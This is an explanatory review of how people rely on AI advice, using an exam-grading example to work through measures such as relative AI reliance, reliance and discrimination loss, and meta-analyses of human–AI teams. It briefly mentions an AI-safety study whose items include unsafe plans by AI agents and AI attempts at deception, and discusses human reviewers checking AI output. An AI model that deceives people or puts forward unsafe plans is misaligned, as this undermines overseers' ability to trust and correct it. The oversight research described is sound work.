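A grader who knows only the AI's past record does best to follow it every time, but can't then be more accurate than the AI alone. Fok and Weld compare a more informed policy to that of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. Suppose 10% of the answers are stuffed with keywords, and the AI is right on 60% of those and 93.3% of the rest, or 90% overall. A grader who is right on 70% of both kinds could reach 91% overall by keeping their own score on the keyword-heavy answers and following the AI on the others.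 If the tenth script was full of keywords and the grader knew of this weakness, following the AI was a mistake of strategy too.

The strategy-graded definition is also incomplete, because it compares accepting the AI's answer with rejecting it but leaves out rereading the script. If a minute of rereading would have shown that the AI's 6 was wrong, following the AI was sensible only if the grader had a better use for that minute.

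Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good scores. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with 80% and 50% accuracy. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when it is right. They accept its correct answers and otherwise work alone, which raises Avery's accuracy to 82% and Blake's to 55%. Judged by outcome, their reliance is almost perfect, but Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

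### Measuring switching and holding

Researchers who measure reliance by outcome often report how much correct advice people followed. This can be misleading, because a grader who gave a 4 before seeing the AI's 4 didn't need to rely on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the cases in which a person's first answer and the AI's differ in correctness. They define two rates:

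- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases with the grader wrong and the AI right in which the grader switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases with the grader right and the AI wrong in which the grader holds on to the right answer.

Both rates run from 0 to 1. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used RAIR, and ten used the older approach, which also counts it as over-reliance when a person makes the same mistake as the AI and keeps it.

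RAIR and RSR need to be read together. A grader who never switches to the AI's score has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, and one who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. A grader who switches on a random 30% of disagreements has a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. The two rates add up to 1 for any percentage of random switching, so only a sum above 1 shows that a grader can tell good advice from bad.

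In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was right on half of the 16 reviews each person judged. The table gives the results alongside rates calculated from the skin-cancer study by Cao and colleagues and the ten datasets analysed by Berger and colleagues, both described earlier.

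| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, AI answer only | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Skin-cancer pictures | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Ten datasets | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.14 |

Without highlights, participants switched to 30% of the AI's right answers and 28% of its wrong ones. This suggests that they kept their correct answers mainly because they seldom switched. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the RSR of 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The highlights may have helped a little, since they raised RAIR (p = 0.05) without significantly lowering RSR.

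Other influences raise one rate while lowering the other. People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. The example-based explanations that Casolin and colleagues tested raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed important features, but they also led people to rely more on wrong advice.

A single combined percentage can hide such a trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a 2026 experiment in which explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, agreeing with it more often raises the combined percentage, as with the written reasons in the tutoring experiment.

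### What it takes to beat the AI

Imagine a grader with a RAIR of 0.4 and an RSR of 0.8 who marks 200 scripts.

| Right before the final decision | Scripts | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 115 | 115 |
| Only the grader | 25 | 20 |
| Only the AI | 45 | 18 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 153 |

The grader alone would have scored 115 + 25 = 140 scripts correctly, and the AI alone 115 + 45 = 160. With the AI scores, the grader scored 13 more scripts correctly than they would have alone, but copying every AI score would have raised the total by 20.

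The table rests on two assumptions about the scripts outside the two rates. The grader never abandons a score that the AI shares and that is right, and never finds the right score when both start out wrong. The number right at the end is then

115 + 25 × RSR + 45 × RAIR.

To beat the AI, this must exceed 160, so

RAIR > 1 − (25/45) × RSR.

With an RSR of 0.8, RAIR must be above 0.556, so the grader has to accept at least 26 of the 45 available corrections rather than 18. Becoming harder to mislead would not be enough, because a grader with a RAIR of 0.4 would end on 158 even with a perfect RSR.

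The threshold changes if the assumptions fail. If the AI's comments prompt the grader to find the right score on three of the 15 scripts that both had wrong, the grader needs a RAIR above 22/45, or 0.489. If the grader instead wrongly changes three scores that both had right, the threshold rises to 28/45, or 0.622.

Schemmer and colleagues give a general form of the test for beating the AI, which appeared earlier in the example of 100 scripts: RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA. Here IA is the number of cases in which only the grader was right at first, and CA is the number in which only the AI was right. If the grader is more accurate than the AI, the harder test is to beat the grader alone, which requires RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA.

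They then define reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. This is hard to reconcile with their own advice that people should always follow an AI that is better than them on average if its errors are random and nobody can detect them. Always following the AI can only match its performance, so by their definition the best available policy would never be appropriate.

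Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a lower limit on the share of an AI's scores that a grader can accept and still be more accurate than the AI. Calculating it doesn't require blind scores. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 scripts, a grader can correct at most 10 scores. To be more accurate than the AI, they must introduce fewer errors than they correct, so they must change fewer than 20 scores in total. A grader who accepts less than 80% of the scores therefore can't beat this AI, however good their judgement. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, like the one in the example, the limit is 60%.

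Schoeffer and colleagues also show that luck can easily be mistaken for skill in a small sample. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person accepts seven of its answers at random and reverses the other three. The person will get more decisions right than the AI about 18% of the time.

### Relying too little, or on the wrong scripts

The grader in the example could do better by following the AI more often or by choosing better when to follow it, but RAIR and RSR don't show how much each change would help. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to work this out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how often each answer is right in similar cases. This decision-maker can only choose between the two answers.

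To apply this to the 200 scripts, suppose the grader and the AI make the same mistake on the 15 that both get wrong, so they disagree on 70. Suppose also that the only useful clue is whether an answer is full of keywords.

| Scripts with a disagreement | Grader right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 keyword-heavy answers | 20 | 10 |
| 40 other answers | 5 | 35 |

The ideal decision-maker sides with the grader on the keyword-heavy answers and with the AI on the rest, and gets 115 + 20 + 35 = 170 scripts right. Guo and colleagues call this total the *rational benchmark*. Their *rational baseline* is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve by following either the grader or the AI on every script, which here is the AI's 160. Choosing script by script can therefore add at most 10 correct scripts.

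The real grader followed the AI on only 23 of the 70 disagreements (18 correctly and 5 wrongly), while the ideal decision-maker followed it on 40. How well could anyone do with just 23? The best plan is to use them all on answers without many keywords, where the AI is right seven times in eight. This would give about 157 correct scores on average. The grader's shortfall of 17 scripts then divides into two parts:

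- *Reliance loss* is the drop from 170 to 157. The grader loses about 13 scripts by following the AI too rarely.
- *Discrimination loss* is the drop from 157 to 153. The grader loses about 4 more by following it on the wrong scripts.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 10 scripts that careful choosing can add, to compare experiments with different scales. This grader more urgently needs to follow the AI more often. If discrimination loss had been larger, the grader would have needed better clues about which scores to doubt.

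Even the ideal decision-maker adopts five wrong AI scores and rejects ten correct ones, which gives a RAIR of 0.78 and an RSR of 0.80. Judged by outcome, these are 15 cases of inappropriate reliance, but judged by strategy none of them are, because nothing the decision-maker knew would have justified a different choice.

Measuring the number of correct answers lost also avoids making small departures from the ideal look serious. If a grader and an AI are equally accurate on some type of script, it makes no difference whether the grader follows the AI or their own judgement, but a count of how often they followed the AI could still make this look like a problem.

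Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI together can outperform the AI alone.

They reached a more surprising conclusion about the law-school reasoning questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Such people need explanations that show where the AI is likely to fail, since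 telling them to trust it less would hardly help.

Their third case was an earlier experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Recording a prediction before seeing the AI's made no detectable difference in that experiment. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

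The size of these losses depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. When every case is a different text, there are no identical cases from which to work out how often the AI is right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat each case as its own type, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answer and so judges the grader by outcome again. On the 200 scripts, this would raise the benchmark from 170 to 185 and the discrimination loss from 4 scripts to 10, although the grader would be no worse at using the available clues. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method sets an upper limit, and their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together. The broad pattern therefore seems more trustworthy than the exact figures.

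### Scores that are partly right

All these measures treat an answer as right or wrong, but a grader can move partway towards the AI score. In each row of the next table, the reference score is 4 and the grader moves halfway.

| Blind score | AI score | Assisted score | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The grader in the top row has halved their error, but the final score is still wrong, so it lowers RAIR as much as ignoring the AI would. The move from 4 to 5 lowers RSR as much as a move to 6 would. In the bottom row, the grader reaches the right score by choosing the midpoint between two wrong ones, and neither rate includes the script. Counting every score within a point of the reference as right would make these results less harsh, but it would also hide all one-point errors.

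Schemmer et al., Guo et al. and Schoeffer et al. all acknowledge that their methods don't yet cover such scores. Research on advice has long used a measure that does, the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves from their first answer divided by the distance between that answer and the advice. But the weight of advice is 0.5 in all three rows, so it shows how far the grader moved and not whether they should have. A study of grading could report the average change in error separately for scripts where the AI's score was closer to the reference than the grader's first score, and scripts where the grader's was closer. This would keep the idea behind RAIR and RSR while also counting partial corrections.

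Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide a benchmark that does work for graded scores. They separate the value of the AI's information, if used perfectly, from what a real person loses by using it badly. The earlier grader, whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, moves only 30% of the way to each AI score. This reduces their average squared error from 1.00 to 0.51, but the best weighting would reduce it to 0.20. The AI's information is therefore worth 0.80, of which the grader gains 0.49 and loses 0.31 by moving too little. The AI makes a person's decisions worse only when the loss from misuse is greater than the value of the information. Unlike Guo and colleagues' method, this one doesn't show how much of the loss comes from relying on the AI too little and how much from relying on it in the wrong cases.

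### The effect of asking for a blind score

RAIR and RSR can only be calculated if graders give their own score before seeing the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded a first answer. But people may be less willing to change an answer once they have committed to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their participants' low RAIR.

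The reanalysed re-arrest experiment suggests that answering before seeing the AI's advice brings how much people rely on the AI closer to the right level, but makes them slightly worse at judging when to rely on it. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. People who answered first accepted the AI's advice less often, which brought their acceptance rate closer to the AI's accuracy. But they were worse at choosing which answers to accept, and were less accurate overall.

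A school could therefore measure a high RSR in a trial where teachers score each script before seeing the AI score, then find that teachers are misled more often when they see the AI score from the start. They might also accept more of its corrections. Guo and colleagues' framework avoids some of this difficulty because different people can supply the human answer and make the final decision. One group of teachers could score the scripts without AI, and another could score them with the AI score in view. Schemmer and colleagues similarly suggest using unassisted answers to model what a person would have said. Both methods avoid changing how the assisted grader works, but they estimate that grader's first judgement instead of recording it. When competent graders often disagree, the estimate will frequently be wrong for an individual script.

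The rates published so far are also a poor guide to what teachers would do, since 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used lay people or crowdworkers. A department would have to measure the rates for its own graders, and it would need many scripts. In the 200-script example, RSR depends on only 25 scripts, so one more or one fewer misdirection changes it by 0.04.

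## When a grader and an AI together outperform either alone

In the 200-script example, the grader marked better with the AI's help than without it but would have done better still by copying the AI. Experiments in many fields have produced the same result on average, but the results varied widely, and some ways of combining people and AI have outperformed either alone.

### Results across 106 experiments

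*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

The researchers compared results across such different tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation of performance, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 percentage points.

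| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

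Scoring is a decision task because the grader chooses from a fixed range, while writing comments for a student would count as a creation task. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and may be due to chance, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence had no significant effect.

Whether a person and an AI together outperformed either alone depended most on which of them was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either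 alone.

The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. There may also be a simpler reason. People tend to keep their own answers, so their assisted performance stays fairly close to what they could do alone. A few good corrections are then enough for someone already ahead of the AI to outperform either alone, while someone far behind first has to make up the whole gap.

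### Objections to the average

The experiments differed so much that their average is a poor guide to results at any one school. When the person and AI together were compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, almost 98% of the variation in results was beyond what sampling error would produce. The average also depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. If the AI had been stronger in seven out of ten comparisons, the last two rows of the table would average roughly the overall −0.23. If people had been stronger in seven out of ten, the average would be about +0.16.

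The choice of baseline also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. The baseline is the person or the AI alone, whichever did better in the experiment, and when the two are closely matched, the better one was probably a little lucky. Some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 items, so luck could easily affect the result.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers had conditions with such feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the pooled effect of combining them was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without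 it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The difference was larger when people also saw explanations, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that people and AI are bound to do badly together. It is less reassuring about marking in schools today, because teachers seldom find out whether a score was right, so their situation is more like the experiments without feedback.

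Another objection is that the AI systems in the 2024 analysis are out of date, and most were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore built *AutoAnalysis*, a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments narrowed the second gap to −0.20.

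Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be compared with the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI can't show whether the people were needed. The automation is also a weakness, because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI agreed with the first on 83% of decisions about which papers to include at the full-text stage, although the disagreements were cases in which it couldn't get the full text. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments support the same conclusion.

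### Why the overlap of errors matters

A grader and an AI can correct each other's errors only where those errors differ. If both scores are too high for the same reason, averaging them leaves the error in place.

For numerical scores, the effect of overlap can be calculated. Suppose the grader's and the AI's errors have standard deviations (spreads) of s_G and s_A and a correlation of ρ, and that neither scorer is too harsh or too generous on average. The error of the plain average of their two scores then has a variance of

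(s_G² + s_A² + 2ρ·s_G·s_A) / 4.

The average beats the AI alone when this is smaller than s_A², which simplifies to

s_G² + 2ρ·s_G·s_A < 3s_A².

Take a grader with a spread of 1.0 points and an AI with a spread of 0.8.

| Correlation of errors | Left side | Right side | Spread of the average | Better than the AI's 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 0.85 | No |

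The two scorers are equally good in both rows, and only the overlap of their errors differs. The break-even point is a correlation of 0.575.

In the second row, no weighting of the two scores is more accurate than the AI score alone. The most accurate weighted average gives the grader's score a positive weight only if the correlation ρ is below s_A/s_G, which here is exactly 0.8. At that correlation the best weight for the grader is zero, so the department might as well use only the AI score. With a correlation of 0.2, the best weight for the grader is 36%, and the spread falls to 0.68, only slightly better than the plain average.

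*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a similar limit for right-or-wrong answers. If two judges' errors are correlated above a certain level, no method of combining their answers by confidence can beat the better judge. This limit becomes stricter as the judges become more accurate. The paper's numerical examples are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the result is more useful than its exact thresholds.

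Departments rarely know these quantities in advance. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person can be sure of gaining from an AI without knowing exactly how closely its predictions follow the truth. If the AI has at least some known minimum of skill and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, the person is guaranteed to do better by giving its prediction a small weight than by ignoring it. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if the AI is skilled enough, or the person's judgement noisy enough, to offset the correlation. In both cases the guarantee is only of beating the person alone, which is easier than beating both the person and the AI.

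Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and those of language models were positively correlated in data from forecasting and social science. Telling the models to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

If a department's reference scores are uncertain, it will probably overestimate the correlation between its graders' errors and the AI's, because an error in a reference score looks like a mistake shared by the grader and the AI. If the errors in the example were independent but the reference scores had a spread of 0.5 points around the correct ones, the measured correlation would be about 0.24.

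Medical diagnosis shows the benefit of combining judgements that have different errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, in which groups that included both people and AI systems outperformed groups of only people or only AI systems. But combining judgements doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of how new ventures would do. Combining the best human's predictions with the best model's gave no improvement over that model alone, and adding weaker forecasters to strong ones generally made the predictions worse.

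### Assisting every decision or dividing the cases

In most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision on every item. An alternative is to divide the items, so that the AI decides some alone and people decide the rest. The gain over the AI alone is then easy to calculate:

gain = share of items given to people × (people's accuracy − the AI's accuracy on those items).

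People can therefore be worse than the AI overall and still improve the result, provided someone can find items on which they are better.

Jain and colleagues did this with the factuality ratings described at the start. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

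About five people rated each of the 1,918 sentences without help. Individual ratings were 75.1% accurate, and taking the majority vote on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences (14.6% of the total) where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

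Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so a new set would probably show a smaller gain. In the other arrangement they tried, people rated every sentence with AI assistance. They did better than people without it but no better than the AI alone, largely because the AI was so accurate on the many sentences where it was confident.

### Evidence without a verdict

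Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of assistance on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. A separate group of about 72 people used each form, and a further group worked without help. Only the form that showed the AI's search results and chosen quotations, with none of its reasoning or verdicts, significantly improved accuracy.

With this evidence, people were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed their accuracy, perhaps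 because there was so much to read.

A grading tool could do something similar by quoting the passages relevant to each criterion and leaving out the score. For the fire-and-wine answer, it would hide the 6 and show the sentence about expensive wine next to the model answer's definition of efficiency. The grader would then see that the answer gives an example but omits the ratio.

When the researchers collected more ratings with this evidence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which produced the 91.3% overall accuracy. The evidence accounts for only part of this result, because combining votes from several people also raised it, and a school will rarely have five graders for one script. With a single evidence-assisted rater per sentence, at the 73.3% accuracy from the first test, overall accuracy would have been about 89.6%.

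Practice probably helped too, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, with more experienced raters, unassisted individuals reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1%. Dividing the sentences by confidence still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%, but the evidence no longer helped significantly. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence were now less accurate than those who had no help. Assistance that helps new markers may therefore make them less accurate once they have more experience.

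When cases are divided between people and the AI, the overall figure does not show how many errors are in the cases nobody checks. In the 91.3% arrangement, about 43 errors remained among the 280 sentences that people rated and about 125 among the 1,638 that nobody looked at. Roughly three quarters of the remaining errors were therefore in sentences the AI had scored confidently. An exam board using this method would need some way to find them, such as having graders blind-score a random sample of the scripts with confident AI scores.

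### A harder test of both approaches

The factuality study covered one task, in which the confidence figure was unusually informative. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested both approaches on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts at deception. They recruited 416 raters and took the most common answer among three raters for each item. These panels were right on 62.5% of the items without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

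On 12.7% of all items, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two answers to pick could have been right on 78.0%.

In one form of assistance, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. The panels' accuracy rose on items the AI had got right but fell on items it had got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first method and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. The researchers caution that the design doesn't prove that the assistance caused these changes.

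The arithmetic of averaging explains how help can have this effect. In the example where the grader has a spread of 1.0, the AI has a spread of 0.8 and their errors correlate at 0.2, the grader might move 30% of the way toward every AI score. The grader's spread would then fall to 0.78, but the correlation with the AI's errors would rise to about 0.48. The grader would be more accurate but a less independent check on the AI.

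Raters also decided less in these designs than the researchers intended. When Sonnet's first answer was wrong but one of its other two was right, raters choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. On the questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

Dividing the items between the human and the AI didn't help either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone. Part of the problem was that Sonnet's stated confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough (AUC 0.73) to identify most of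 the items where a person should overrule it.

These results are compatible with the factuality study, which estimated confidence from 50 runs per sentence on one kind of task and chose its threshold on the same data. Shi and colleagues used at most five runs and applied rules fitted on some items to others, including items from two datasets not used to fit the rules. A department should therefore test its rule on new scripts from each subject before relying on it.

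A grader and an AI can also divide the work within an item. For example, the grader might judge an essay's argument while the AI checks its calculations. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of +0.22 over the better of the human or AI alone was not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results (p = 0.031), but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat this result as something to test in future experiments.

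### Delegation in a quiz tournament

People can also divide the work themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues had 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams that each drafted two AI agents from a pool of 16. On some questions the agents could answer on their own, and a wrong answer lost the team points or its chance to answer. Before each of these questions, a team could silence an agent for the rest of the game.

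The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by silencing agents than they would have by leaving them on. They obtained 79% of the gain available to someone with perfect foresight. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after an agent had lost points.

On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with explanations and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The players alone were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen agent 59.4%. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the right one of its two agents. This is the clearest success in this section. However, the best agents in the pool reached about 80% on their own, so a team with one of them may have gained little.

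According to the paper's figures, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer and switched from a correct answer of their own to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. These rates correspond to a RAIR of about 0.96 and an RSR of about 0.98, far better than in the experiments described in the previous section.

The type of question probably explains much of this. A quiz player who can't recall a name may recognise it at once and can check it against the clues, but a grader can't recognise a score of 4 as correct in the same way. About half the time, the players also had no answer or little confidence in one, so they had little to defend. The question writers had targeted weaknesses of people and AI, which made it more likely that one would know what the other didn't.

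The teams did much worse when an agent shared their mistake. When one of their two agents agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When teams used confidence figures to settle disagreements, they were right only 52.3% of the time. But teams learned from watching their agents. When the agents disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Gor and colleagues observed this improvement without an experimental comparison, but it fits Berger and colleagues' argument that people need feedback to learn when an AI is reliable.

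### An early study of AI critics

People who train AI systems have the same problem as graders when they rate an answer whose faults are hard to see. In the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, much like the planted errors in the video experiment, and then CriticGPT and other contractors reviewed it. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per review.

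In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors in the assisted condition started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. On code with bugs that an earlier contractor had already found, the assisted critiques covered the serious problems much more fully than critiques by people working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of people working alone. The paper shows these rates only in charts. Another contractor preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

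This pattern arose because contractors often deleted the model's comments but seldom added their own, which removed false alarms without finding much that the model had missed. Whether this counts as complementary performance depends on the measure. The teams didn't catch more problems than the model, but for a given number of false alarms, they were more thorough than any version of the model alone.

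McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When other contractors re-rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the first group saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. OpenAI also reports that contractors sometimes made mistakes after seeing critiques that described nonexistent bugs.

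### What is left for the grader

As the AI improves, a grader of the same skill adds less. Suppose the AI's spread in the earlier example falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the grader's stays at 1.0. The plain average is then worse than the AI alone unless their errors are negatively correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the best weighting gives the grader's score 14% of the weight and reduces the spread only from 0.50 to 0.48. That gain would hardly justify paying for a full set of human marks. The grader would be more useful on a small set of scripts where the AI does badly, if someone can identify them.

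Two studies give some idea of what share of items people get right and the AI gets wrong. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two small models trained to judge research pitches were right on 62.9% of 89 pitches in management, while the majority view of 48 experts was right on 41.6%. The experts were right and the models wrong on 13 pitches (14.6%). In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. That study used a small model, GPT-5-mini, so the share may be even lower with the strongest current models.

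Shi and colleagues found a higher figure, 12.7%, partly because they excluded tasks that AI models already got right at least 70% of the time. Their figure is a fair estimate for tasks that are hard for AI, but too high for tasks it already does well.

These shares include lucky answers. A coin toss would be right on half of the yes-or-no questions that an AI got wrong, but nobody could improve on the AI by consulting it. Shi and colleagues also found that human and AI errors were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Gemini (0.60), which they take as a sign that a person offers more new information than a second AI. That may well be right, but careless human answers would also lower the correlation.

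Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very serious errors can be worth involving even if the AI is better on average. In marking, such errors could involve scripts close to a pass mark or answers so unusual that the rubric doesn't cover them.

Jain and colleagues add that people are right by definition about what people want. Some marking decisions are of this kind. An examiner who decides that an unexpected method deserves full credit is helping to set the standard, and the AI's score can't be judged until that decision is made. Someone also has to blind-score enough scripts to show where the AI is reliable, and do so again whenever the model or the exam changes.
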